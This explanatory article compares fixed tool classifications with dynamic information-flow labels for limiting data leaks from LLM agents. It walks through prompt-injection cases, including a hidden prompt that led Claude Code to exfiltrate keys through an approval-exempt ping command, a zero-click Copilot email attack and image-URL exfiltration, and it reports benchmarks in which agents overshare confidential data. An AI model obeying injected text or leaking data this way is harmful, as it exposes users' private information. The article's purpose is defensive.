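# Fixed tool classifications and dynamic information-flow labels for limiting data leaks from LLM agents

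## What can leak from an agent, and what a label does

An LLM agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop and equips with tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, open a file, fetch a web page or send a message. Such an agent can read a payroll file and a public newsletter, then write to somebody outside the company. Its operator has two broad ways to prevent the payroll figures from leaking. The operator can give each tool a fixed sensitivity label before the agent runs and use those labels to restrict which tools the agent may call. Or the operator can label the data, keep the labels attached while the agent works, and check them before the agent sends anything out. Labelling the data is a form of information-flow control, a branch of computer security about fifty years old that researchers have begun to adapt to language models in the last few years.

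### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that most agents share. The conversation history starts with the developer's instructions and the user's request. A program passes this history to the model, along with a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with arguments it has chosen, such as an email address and the text to send there. If the model requests a tool call, the program makes the call, appends the result to the history and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. The model's context is all the text it receives at one step.

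To send an email, the model produces a request, which the surrounding program either carries out or rejects. The operator can therefore add a check there that does not depend on the model's good behaviour.

Before each query, the program also flattens the history into a single string. A salary figure that arrived at step two is still there at step nine, next to a stranger's email, and the model can draw on either one for any argument it writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, traces much of the difficulty to the fact that trusted and untrusted material enter the model as one stream of tokens, with nothing in it that reliably separates instructions from data. Mixing also makes agents useful, because an assistant that could see only one person's documents at a time could not compare them with someone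 else's.

### An attacker, or a mistake

An attacker can cause an agent to send data from a mixed context to the wrong destination. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the model follows them as though its user had written them. Costa and colleagues assume an attacker who can neither see nor alter the exchanges between program and model, but can tamper with some of the data that tools return and observe some of the effects of tool calls. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for developers, gives an example from the code-hosting service GitHub. An outsider opens an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository, asking for information from a private one. An agent working for someone with access to both reads the issue, fetches the private material and posts it as a public comment.

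Attackers can use email in the same way. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing messages written to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. In December 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the victim clicking anything. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that the attack began with hidden instructions in an email the victim had not opened. Faisal adds that Microsoft has patched all three flaws and that the finders know of no affected customers.

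An agent can also leak data without an attacker, by oversharing. In Microsoft's example, a user named Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered mail. One message, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but isn't yet allowed to see them. The agent's helpful reply to Marco includes the figures.

Several recent benchmarks measure this kind of mistake. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and calendars. Each task had a list, hidden from the agents, of details that certain recipients should not receive. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a candidate, and an agent built on GPT-6 Astra found a background-check record and passed it to the hiring manager, who did not need it. On a single run, the share of tasks with at least one such leak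 ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code framework to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. These shares rose by 4 to 19 percentage points when a task was counted as leaking if any of five runs leaked. All 12 agents completed more than 93% of the tasks, so the leaks are not explained by an inability to do the work.

Those rates don't show how often agents leak in ordinary office work, because Guo and colleagues kept only the tasks on which another agent had already leaked and worded the instructions to invite extra detail, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. The differences between kinds of data probably carry over better to ordinary work. Averaged over the agents, credit-card details leaked in 17.1% of cases and personal preferences in 84.7%. The models seem to have learned to recognize strings that look secret, which is a different skill from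 determining who should receive which information.

In *CI-Work* (2026), Fu, Qin and colleagues found lower but still substantial violation rates in simulated company workflows, from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3, both early-2025 models. Answers that conveyed more of the information a task needed also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of 0.40. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), Goel and Gurevych compared leaks by three different agents with runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 completed two of the same scenarios without leaking, which shows that those two tasks could be done without a leak.

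The cause of a leak matters less to the design of a control than one might expect. Microsoft's rule of thumb is that whatever an agent can do at its user's request, it can also do because of a model error or an injected instruction. *APPA* (2026), a design for enforcing labels on agents, starts from the same premise and treats every tool call the model proposes as suspect, since any of them could result from injection, hallucination or poor reasoning.

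### Sources, sinks and labels

A source is anything that brings data into the agent, such as a mailbox or a file store. A sink sends data to where someone else can see it, or changes something outside the agent. One tool can be both. Fetching a web page brings in data, but it also sends the page's address to whoever runs the server. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for controlling what agents do at the command line, notes that fetching a public address is normally harmless "*unless* the url contains confidential data".

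Real attacks have used less obvious sinks. In one case that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses, the ChatGPT application for Mac displayed an invisible image whose address contained the user's conversation. In another, a prompt hidden in a code file got the coding agent Claude Code to read secret keys and then run `ping`, a command that tests whether a machine is reachable. The keys were sent out inside the name that `ping` looked up. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had mistakenly exempted `ping`.

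A label is metadata attached to an item of data. A confidentiality label records who may read the item, and an integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source. Labels are useful only if there are rules for comparing and combining them.

The comparison is a partial order, written ⊑. If ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂, then ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁, and data may move from a place labeled ℓ₁ to a place labeled ℓ₂. The order is partial because some pairs of labels may not be comparable. The combination is the join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both inputs (their least upper bound). A set of labels in which every pair has a join is roughly what the literature means by a lattice. Strictly, every pair in a lattice must also have a greatest lower bound, which Costa and colleagues do not need.

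The simplest confidentiality lattice has two labels, L for public and H for secret, with L ⊑ H. Joining L with L gives L, and joining anything with H gives H.

A richer one uses readers sets. Each label is the set of people who may read the data, and a smaller set is more restrictive, so R₁ ⊑ R₂ holds when everyone in R₂ is also in R₁. Take data x, which A, B and C may read, and data y, which B, C and D may read. Anybody who is to see a text drawn from both must have the right to see each of them. The sets that satisfy this are those that lie inside both {A,B,C} and {B,C,D}, and the least restrictive of those is the largest, which is the intersection:

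{A,B,C} ⊔ {B,C,D} = {A,B,C} ∩ {B,C,D} = {B,C}

A is excluded because A may not read y, and D because D may not read x. The label of public data is the set of all users, so joining public data with other data leaves the other data's label unchanged. The order in which the agent reads data doesn't affect the final label. Joins never add readers, so over a long session the set of allowed readers can only shrink or stay the same, which leads to the problem of label creep.

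Two levels can't represent which people may read each piece of data. Suppose one note is for Alice and Bob, and another is for Alice and Carol. Neither set of readers contains the other, so neither label ranks above the other. A two-level lattice labels both notes H, which loses the fact that Bob may read only the first and Carol only the second.

Data may go out through a sink if every recipient is in the data's readers set. For example, in Alex's inbox, Priya's message has the label {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. If the agent reads both and then writes a reply, the reply's label is their intersection, {Alex}, so it may not go to Marco without somebody's approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her message, the reply's label would have been {Alex, Marco} and it could have gone to him.

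Integrity labels follow the same pattern with trusted (T) and untrusted (U), where T ⊑ U. One untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Costa and colleagues also describe a finer version in which the label is the set of people who may have written the data. The join of two such labels is their union, since anyone who could have influenced either input could have influenced the result. Agent systems commonly pair an integrity label with a confidentiality label, so the least restrictive pair is trusted and public, and the most restrictive is untrusted and secret.

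An integrity label can stop a stranger's email from steering the agent, but it would not have helped Alex if Priya and Marco were both trusted colleagues. Checking confidentiality labels alone does not prevent an injection from influencing a tool call, as Costa and colleagues note. It limits the damage, because the data cannot reach anyone outside its readers set, whatever made the agent try to send it.

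### Where the idea comes from

The confidentiality half goes back to David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who formalised the US military's rules for classified documents in the early 1970s. Under these rules, a person or process may not read above its own level or write below it. Kenneth Biba later reversed the rules to protect integrity, and *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies both models to agents. In 1976 Dorothy Denning generalised the rules into a lattice, in which the order of the labels determines which flows are permitted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, places current agent defences in this tradition. One variant of the Bell–LaPadula model let a process start at a low level and rise as its work required, much as an agent's context grows more sensitive with each document it opens.

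The strictest guarantee in this tradition is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. A system has this property if changing only its secret inputs never changes its public outputs. This also rules out leaks that involve no copied text. For example, if an assistant writes "see you Monday" to an outsider only when a confidential file shows that a deal has closed, the message reveals that the deal has closed even though it contains nothing from the file.

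Costa and colleagues judge noninterference too strict for agents, because enforcing it would come close to banning every call with a publicly visible effect once the agent has made any call that might read a secret. They use a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of data but not inferences from which tools the agent calls and in what order. It also doesn't cover leaks through timing or the length of network packets. That seems a reasonable trade for an office assistant, but it means that a label system's guarantee of "no leaks" is narrower than the phrase suggests.

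The word "static" causes some confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. In programming-language security, a static analysis examines a program before it runs, and a dynamic one follows it while it runs. SPA is static in this sense, although its labels belong to the data. Its planner writes a complete plan, and a checker carries labels through every step and rejects an unsafe plan before any tool runs. Kim and colleagues instead use "static" for lists of permitted files and network addresses fixed in advance. A tool classification is static in this second sense, for which "fixed" is a less ambiguous word. The operator gives `send_mail` a label once, and the label is the same on every call, whatever text the call contains.

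### Alice's assistant

This invented example compares the two approaches on the same tasks. Alice has an assistant with four tools, `read_mail`, `read_file`, `fetch_web` and `send_mail`. It works with her permissions and can reach four pieces of data. Anyone may read the newsletter in her inbox and a public web page. Only Alice and Bob may read an email from Bob about salaries, and only Alice, Bob and Carol may read a product plan. Dan is an outsider. Alice gives the assistant six tasks, each in a fresh session.

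| Task | What goes out | Who may read it | Who receives it | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward the newsletter to Dan | The newsletter | Anyone | Dan | No |
| 2. Send Carol a summary of the plan | Text drawn from the plan | Alice, Bob, Carol | Carol | No |
| 3. Send Bob a summary of the plan and the salary email | Text drawn from both | Alice, Bob | Bob | No |
| 4. Send Carol that same summary | Text drawn from both | Alice, Bob | Carol | Yes |
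| 5. Reply to Bob's salary email, then forward the newsletter to Dan | The reply; then the newsletter | Alice, Bob; then anyone | Bob; then Dan | No |
| 6. Read the plan, then fetch a web address that contains its text | The plan's text, inside the address | Alice, Bob, Carol | Whoever runs the web server | Yes |

The summary in tasks 3 and 4 includes salary figures, and its readers set is {Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Alice, Bob} = {Alice, Bob}. The two tasks use the same tools on the same data and differ only in the recipient. Task 5 ends with the same message as task 1, but the assistant has just handled salary data. The newsletter it sends to Dan is unaltered and contains no salary information. In task 6, the plan leaves through a tool whose name suggests reading, and the server's owner is not in the plan's readers set.

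The tally covers only confidentiality. The newsletter and the web page come from outside and could carry hidden instructions, but a task counts as a leak only if text reaches someone who isn't allowed to read it, whether because of an attack or a model's mistake.

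## Classifying tools before the agent runs

An operator who relies on fixed labels makes all the decisions before the agent receives its first request. The operator first lists every tool the agent can call, including bundled ones. For each tool, the operator marks what data it can return, whether an outsider could have written any of that data, and who can see what a call sends, including the arguments to tools that seem only to read. Finally, the operator decides which tools the agent may not combine.

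For Alice's assistant, the inventory looks like this:

| Tool | Most restricted data it can return | Could an outsider have written what it returns? | Who could see what a call sends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | The salary email (Alice, Bob) | Yes | Nobody new |
| `read_file` | The product plan (Alice, Bob, Carol) | No | Nobody new |
| `fetch_web` | A public page (anyone) | Yes | Whoever runs the web server |
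| `send_mail` | Nothing | No | Anyone with an email address |

These classifications describe worst cases. Most of what `read_mail` returns may be newsletters, but its label has to cover the salary email. The model fills in the address for `send_mail`, so that tool's potential audience is everyone. The "No" for `read_file` is correct only if outsiders can't put files in the folder it reads.

### The lethal trifecta

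The best-known combination rule comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against giving an agent three capabilities together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect the requested data and send it out. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such holes in their own products by blocking the route out. Nobody does this for users who combine tools from several sources, which MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools) makes easy. Willison advises these users to avoid the combination entirely and not to rely on filters that detect attacks, because catching 95% of attacks is not good enough in web security.

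Checking a tool set against the rule takes a few seconds. One lists each tool's capabilities and rejects the set if all three appear. In Alice's inventory, `read_mail` reads private data and untrusted content, `read_file` reads private data, `fetch_web` reads untrusted content and can communicate externally, and `send_mail` can communicate externally. Three of the six possible pairs pass: `read_mail` with `read_file`, `read_file` with `send_mail`, and `fetch_web` with `send_mail`. Every set of three fails, as does the full set. A single product can fail on its own. For example, GitHub's MCP server had all three capabilities, enough for the kind of leak through a public issue described earlier.

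The pair `read_file` and `send_mail` passes because neither tool brings in text where an outsider could plant an instruction. The model can still send the product plan to Dan by mistake, much as Alex's assistant overshared with Marco. An operator who wants to guard against mistakes as well as attacks needs a stricter rule that never gives an agent both access to private data and a way to communicate externally, whatever else it reads.

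An operator can apply rules like these in two ways. One is to never give the agent a forbidden combination of tools. The other is to give the agent all its tools and have the surrounding program track which ones it has called and block any call that would complete a forbidden combination. The second way is more permissive, because an assistant that has read nothing private can still send mail. It is still a fixed-label control, since the tools' labels never change and the program doesn't need to examine the content of any text.

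### Required tags and four levels of enforcement

A rule with three capabilities is easy to remember but doesn't closely fit any particular job. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives the rules for each agent from the harm that agent could do. Its example is a calendar agent with three tools, `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its notice to the user's colleagues.

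They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use in aviation, to find such hazards in advance. The developer lists the people the agent affects, what each of them values, and how each could lose it. For example, the user values privacy, and the other attendees value hearing about changes promptly. The developer then works out which behaviour would cause each loss and, for the important ones, writes rules precise enough for a program to enforce. The calendar agent has two rules. The first is that no email may give an event's details, or anything derived from them, to someone who isn't attending. The second is that each `update_event` call must lead directly to one email to every attendee.

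Such rules need information that MCP doesn't reliably supply, because it makes descriptive hints about tools optional. Doshi and colleagues would require tags instead. A server would have to give at least a tool's capabilities (read-only, write-only, read-write, execute and so on), the confidentiality of the data, and a trust level for the output. A program that sits between the agent and its tools could then enforce rules at four levels:

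- It blocks some flows outright, such as private data going into `send_email`.
- It requires others, such as the notice to each attendee.
- It allows some without asking anybody, such as the first notice to each attendee after a change.
- It asks the user to confirm the rest, for example when an email might need to include something private.

The proposal is partly dynamic, because its tags can attach to data as well as to tools. One of its sample rules blocks data tagged `private` from reaching any tool tagged `external_write`. The `external_write` tag is fixed, but the `private` tag can differ from one calendar event to the next, so the same tool call may be allowed for one event and blocked for another. Doshi and colleagues also describe a version based only on tools, which bars `send_email` after `list_events`. If that ban lasts for the whole session, it conflicts with the rule about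 notices, because the agent has to list events to find the clash and then can't email anyone about the new time.

To check that these rules can work together, Doshi and colleagues modelled the system in Alloy, a language for describing structures in formal logic. The model contains execution steps, tools and messages, with confidentiality and integrity labels, and defines a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length for a leak. It quickly found private data going into an external email when the rules were left out, but found no violation when they were included. Some useful sequences were still possible under the rules, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants without private details. The analysis covers a small abstract system in which every label is correct, and the team had yet to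 build the program that would intercept a real agent's calls.

### Who supplies the labels

A tool's developer knows best what the tool returns, while the operator knows whose data it is and who should see it. MCP lets the developer describe how the tool behaves. On its blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to a tool: whether it only reads, whether the changes it makes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with an open-ended outside world. None of them covers confidentiality, so a mail reader and a weather lookup can carry identical hints. The read-only hint can also mislead an operator who is worried about leaks. For example, `fetch_web` modifies nothing, but the plan leaks through it in task 6.

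Many tools lack even these hints. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 MCP servers, chosen from GitHub by popularity and then screened by hand. Of the servers' 1,856 tools, 325 had annotations. All the tools had a written description, but 65.19% of the descriptions stated only the tool's basic function, and 7.00% included a security restriction, a warning against misuse or a limit on access.

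Two other surveys give different rates. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, queried the remote servers in MCP's official registry. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the registry and got 195 to start.

| Survey | Where the tools came from | Tools | Share with no annotations |
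|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Popular GitHub projects | 1,856 | 82.5% |
| Afsar | Random draw of local servers | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Trofimov and Novikov | Reachable remote servers | 98,291 | 26.0% |

The lowest figure is largely due to one publisher, which supplied 45% of the tools in that survey and filled in all four hints on every one. Without that publisher's tools, the share with no annotations rises to 47.2%. The presence of a hint is weak evidence that anyone thought about that particular tool. In Afsar's sample, 72 servers had annotations on every tool and 122 had none, which looks more like a habit or a template than a judgement about each tool. Trofimov and Novikov found that hints vary from tool to tool on most annotated servers with several tools, but only 3.1% of all the tools in their census were marked as destructive.

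Some programs that connect to these servers ignore the hints. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a study of how such programs handle approval for destructive tools, reports that the coding agent Codex CLI uses annotations, but two agent-building toolkits, LangChain's MCP adapters and mcp-use, do not. The standard may eventually include a sensitivity label. A Model Context Protocol interest group lists a draft on "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations" and has left open whether tool responses should carry annotations too.

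More complete metadata could still be wrong, because outside servers describe their own tools. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) requires client programs to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious developer could mark an upload tool as read-only to get past any rule that relies on that label. Honest developers also change a tool's code and forget to update its description. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), which measures such mismatches, recommends that client programs check that a tool's description matches its code before showing the tool to the model, and that marketplaces reject tools that don't disclose consequential side effects. Doshi and colleagues think an operator can probably trust the tags on in-house tools, but suggest relying on approved vendors or certified labels for other tools.

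### Deriving and checking labels automatically

Labelling hundreds of tools by hand is tedious, so several groups have tried to automate it. *AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence system, built at ByteDance, that keeps a registry of tools. Each entry covers the tool's parameters, return value and any side effects, such as the folder that a `git_clone` call creates on the local disk. Confidentiality and integrity can each be high, mid or low.

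An automatic labeller fills in these entries from the tools' descriptions before the agent runs. It extracts each tool's parameters and determines whether each one contains data or only refers to it, as a file path does. For each reference, it also determines whether the tool reads or writes the data. It then traces how the return value depends on the inputs, and rates the tool's risk based on where the tool comes from, what it does and what it could leak. The tool's source largely determines the final label. The labeller marks return values low on both confidentiality and integrity if the tool is public and from outside the company, and high on both if it is a trusted internal tool.

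A rule based only on a tool's source would give an in-house mail reader high integrity, even though a stranger may have written the mail. AgentArmor's worked example avoids this by labelling data as well as tools. The email data has its own low-integrity entry in a separate data registry.

The automatic labels can be no more accurate than the tool descriptions they are based on. Wang and colleagues assume that tools behave as specified, so their system doesn't try to defend against tools with deceptive descriptions. A description that states only a tool's basic function also gives the labeller little information. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, AgentArmor cut the attackers' success rate from 41% to 3%. That result is for the whole system, which also uses a language model to trace what influenced each call, so it doesn't show how often the automatic labels were right.

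Running a tool gives evidence that doesn't depend on its description. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants unique strings in files, environment variables and arguments, runs the server, and looks for the strings in the text the server would return to a model. At least one string appeared in the output of 12 of the 33 projects tested this way. If a tool is labeled as returning no private data but its output contains a string from a private file, the label is wrong. Finding no string proves little, because the test calls only some tools and can miss data that a tool has encoded.

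*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compares reading the code with running it on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The keyword search flagged both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it couldn't yet analyse. Running the servers in a sandbox flagged all nine. The test included no harmless servers, so it can't show how many false alarms either method would raise. Audits like these are good at detecting that a tool reads files or opens network connections, but they can't detect that Bob may read one of the files and Carol may not.

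### One label for a mixed mailbox

Even a careful and honest operator cannot choose one fixed label that suits a tool whose results vary in sensitivity. For example, `read_mail` can return both a newsletter and an email about salaries, which need different labels.

The readers sets from the first section make the problem exact. If a fixed label for a source must never be too loose, it has to be the join of the labels of everything the tool could return:

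L(source) = the people allowed to read every item the tool could return

For Alice's mailbox this is {Alice, Bob}, and for Alex's it is {Alex}. A real mailbox with a few hundred correspondents will nearly always come down to its owner. For sinks, the worst case runs the other way, and the audience is the union of the recipients of every possible call:

A(sink) = everyone whom some call to the tool could reach

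A fixed rule that is safe in all cases can let the agent use the sink after the source only if A(sink) ⊆ L(source). For a mailbox and a mail tool, this means that everyone the tool could ever reach may read everything the mailbox could ever hold, even though a single email is safe if its recipients may read its contents. Practically no pairing of a mailbox with a general-purpose mail tool meets this condition. The operator can then accept the block, or choose a looser label and accept some leaks.

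Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, studied what agents do with tools that return too much. In one of their cases, a user asked an agent to take the payment date from a transaction log and email it to an auditor. The file tool returned the entire log, and the agent's email included the credit card number and its security code. They call this data over-exposure and define it as a set:

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

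D_total is everything the source returned, and D_trans is what the agent sent on. D_int is what the user meant to send, and D_nec is what the receiving tool needed to do its job. The over-exposed data, D_OE, is whatever the agent retrieved and sent that is in neither D_int nor D_nec.

To test whether agents send more data than they are asked to, Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from an MCP marketplace, identified the four most common kinds of use (office collaboration, software development, social messaging and data analysis), and built an agent for each. Together the agents had 121 functions, of which the team marked 60 as sources and 24 as sinks by hand. A program compared the functions' input and output types to find which could feed which others, and a language model removed the pairings that made no sense. That left 608 chains from a source to a sink. The team generated about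 five prompts for each chain, 3,035 in all. Each prompt asked the agent to send only certain fields from files and records filled with invented personal and business data. The agents ran on GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model. Three other models voted on whether each extra field an agent sent was necessary.

The agents over-exposed data on at least one prompt in 347 of the 608 chains (57.07%), and on 1,158 of the 3,035 prompts overall (38.15%). In those 1,158 cases, the agents sent 2,756 fields, including 1,803 (65.42%) that they shouldn't have sent. The paper sometimes presents this last figure as a share of all the fields sent, but the figure excludes prompts without over-exposure. The voting seems reliable. When people checked 100 of the leaking prompts for each agent, they found 618 fields correctly flagged, 16 wrongly flagged and 11 missed.

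These rates come from agents built for the experiment and prompts designed to make them follow every possible chain, so they don't predict how often an ordinary user's data would leak. They do show how much extra data can be sent with a legitimate request when no attacker is involved. A fixed label on the file tool would not have helped with the auditor's email, because a confidential label would have blocked the payment date and a public one would have let the card number through. A single label on the log file would have had the same problem, since the file contains both.

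Lin and colleagues recommend splitting broad tools into single-purpose functions. A function that returns only payment dates can safely have a permissive label, because no call to it can return a card number. This approach is useful for databases and other records with named fields, but much less useful for email, because nobody can write a function in advance that returns only the harmless sentences.

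### Fixed labels on the six tasks

If Alice's operator chooses the strict option, every reading tool counts as confidential. Once the assistant has read anything, the program blocks both tools that can send data out, `send_mail` and `fetch_web`, for the rest of the session. A looser option still blocks `fetch_web` but allows `send_mail`.

| Task | Leak? | Both outward tools barred | `send_mail` exempt |
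|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Newsletter to Dan | No | Blocked | Finishes |
| 2. Plan summary to Carol | No | Blocked | Finishes |
| 3. Plan and salary summary to Bob | No | Blocked | Finishes |
| 4. The same summary to Carol | Yes | Leak stopped | Leaks |
| 5. Reply to Bob, then newsletter to Dan | No | Blocked | Finishes |
| 6. Plan text inside a web address | Yes | Leak stopped | Leak stopped |

The strict option stops both leaks but also prevents all four safe tasks from finishing. Alice's assistant can read her mail but can't answer it. Exempting `send_mail` lets all four safe tasks finish but allows the more ordinary of the two leaks, a summary sent to a colleague who shouldn't have all of it.

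A more complex rule can do better than either, but if it depends only on which tools the assistant has called, it must treat tasks 3 and 4 alike. It can't stop the leak to Carol without also blocking the legitimate summary to Bob, so the assistant can finish at most three safe tasks under any such rule that stops both leaks. One rule reaches this limit by blocking `send_mail` once the assistant has used both `read_file` and `read_mail`, and blocking `fetch_web` once it has used either. But this rule would protect Alice less well outside these six tasks, because it would let the assistant forward Bob's salary email to Carol as long as it hadn't opened a file.

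Splitting `send_mail` into one tool per recipient would separate task 3 from task 4, but the operator would then have to maintain a tool for every correspondent. Task 5 would be difficult even if the operator also split the mailbox. A rule that keeps salary data from Dan for the rest of the session would also block the newsletter, because a list of past calls can't show that the newsletter contains nothing from Bob's email.

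### Where fixed labels are enough

Fixed labels add little overhead. At each call the program looks up a label and perhaps a short list of earlier calls, without examining any text or consulting a second model. By comparison, Wang and colleagues measured an overhead of about 21 seconds for AgentArmor, most of it from having a language model work out which earlier text had influenced which call. A lookup also gives the same result however an attacker words an injection.

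An operator can also audit these rules before anything runs. Alice's four tools form only 16 possible sets, counting the empty one, and a person can check them all against the trifecta in a few minutes. A program can do the same for larger collections, or search sequences of calls as the Alloy analysis did. A reviewer can tell from the rules, without test runs, whether the agent can ever send mail after opening a payroll file. Lists of permitted files and network addresses, which some agents already enforce with a sandbox, have the same advantage.

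Fixed classifications lose nothing when each tool handles one class of data. If everything a source can return has the same readers, the join of all those labels is that same label, so the label chosen for the worst case also fits the ordinary case. This holds for an agent that answers customers from a published catalogue, and for one that reads payroll records and can write only to a folder that the payroll staff share. Doshi and colleagues favour narrow agents for a related reason, which is that the wider an agent's job, the harder it is to write down what would count as safe. The operator must keep the classes separate. If somebody saves a draft contract in the catalogue folder, the folder's label becomes wrong, and the agent will go on answering customers as before.

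## Labelling data as it enters the agent

A label on the misfiled draft contract itself, unlike a fixed label on the catalogue folder, could stop the contract from being sent out, provided the program has information on who may read it. The program has to get this information when the file arrives, because afterwards the contract is just more text in the model's context.

A wrapper, which is code around a tool, usually does the labelling. It takes the tool's result, determines a label and passes both to the agent. Costa and colleagues label data this way, as tools read it, instead of labelling a whole data store in advance.

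### Where a label comes from

A wrapper can often derive the label from existing records. A file's access-control list names the people and groups who may open it, so it translates directly into a readers set. Alice's product plan gets {Alice, Bob, Carol} because those three can open it. For an email, Costa and colleagues use the addresses of the sender and recipients, which gives {Alice, Bob} for Bob's message about salaries. Code repositories need only two labels, public and private. Microsoft worked with GitHub to extend GitHub's MCP server, which can now give files and issues the label that matches their repository.

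A public web page has no list of readers, but its source matters for integrity. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web agent could label text by web origin, which is roughly the site it came from.

Records about people can be labelled according to who owns them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a design for preventing privacy leaks from agents, labels every sensitive record belonging to the person concerned as high and treats every destination other than that person or the agent as low. *Kairos* (2026), a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, assigns sensitivity levels to locations and parties, and gives each party a clearance. Incoming data takes the label of its source.

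### Whole result, item or field

Suppose Alice asks for her two latest messages, and `read_mail` returns the newsletter and Bob's salary email together. The wrapper can label this result at three levels of detail.

| What gets its own label | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The whole result | Alice and Bob | Untrusted |
| Each message | Newsletter: anyone. Bob's email: Alice and Bob | Both untrusted |
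| Each field of Bob's email | Alice and Bob, for every field | Sender's address and time of receipt trusted; subject and body untrusted |

If the whole result has one label, only people allowed to read the salary email may read the newsletter, so it can't go to Dan. Labelling each message separately removes that restriction. Labelling each field also lets the agent use the sender's address without treating it as a stranger's text, though it doesn't change who may read Bob's email. In a transaction log, field labels would also help with confidentiality, because the payment date and the card number could have different readers.

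Tools commonly return structured data, with fields nested inside items and items inside a list. Costa and colleagues add a metadata slot at each level, and a label placed there covers everything beneath it. Microsoft's prototype for MCP instead sends a separate list of labels, each with the path of the field it applies to. A label also spreads upwards to any container without its own explicit label.

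Finer labels take more work. To connect a new server to Microsoft's labelling gateway, somebody has to describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that computes its labels, and write or choose a policy for it. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues labelled outputs only one level deep, so a record nested inside another got a single label, which was enough for their tasks.

The extra detail is also lost once both messages are in one context, because the safe label for anything the model writes next is again the join of their labels. Even field labels give the email's whole body a single label. If Bob mentions a salary and a lunch in the same paragraph, nothing in the text marks where the confidential part ends. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists the choice of label granularity as an open research problem, because token boundaries don't show which stretches of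 text should share a label.

### What an outsider controls

The integrity label depends on who could have written each part of the data. Costa and colleagues note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address if the domain has a policy under DMARC, a standard for checking that a message comes from the domain in its "From" line. Some timestamps are also safe because the system generates them. The sender chooses the subject, the body, any attachments and the display name next to the address. DMARC checks only the domain, so the recipient still relies on the sender's company to prevent anyone else from using the sender's address.

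A message from a genuine address can still be unsafe. Bob might paste in a paragraph with hidden instructions from a supplier's website. For this reason, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that authentication must not automatically confer trust.

GitHub has a more detailed scheme for the coding agents that run on its repositories. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five integrity levels:

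- Merged: changes that have become part of the project's main code.
- Approved: content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories.
- Unapproved: content from other contributors, including first-time ones.
- None: content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history.
- Blocked: content from users the maintainers have barred.

An item's starting level depends on its author's relationship to the repository. A maintainer can then raise the item to "approved" with a tag or a thumbs-up, or lower it with a thumbs-down. The thumbs-down overrides any endorsement. The operator chooses a minimum level, and the program removes everything below it before the agent sees the results. An agent that reviews code might see only merged content, while one that sorts bug reports has to see what the public writes.

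This scheme assumes that maintainers' accounts are secure. If an attacker takes one over, the program labels the attacker's comments as approved. GitHub's system also tracked data from private repositories when GitHub Next described it, but did not yet stop that data from leaking.

### Data that arrives without a label

Much of the data an agent reads will have no label. The cautious default is to treat this data as untrusted and let only the user read it. This is safe, but in a company that has labelled few of its files, it blocks nearly as much as the strictest fixed rule.

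A fixed default is easier to work with, but it must be chosen separately for each kind of label. *Kairos* points out that the program only defers an action when it fails to recognise a trusted value, whereas sensitive data leaks if the program fails to recognise it.

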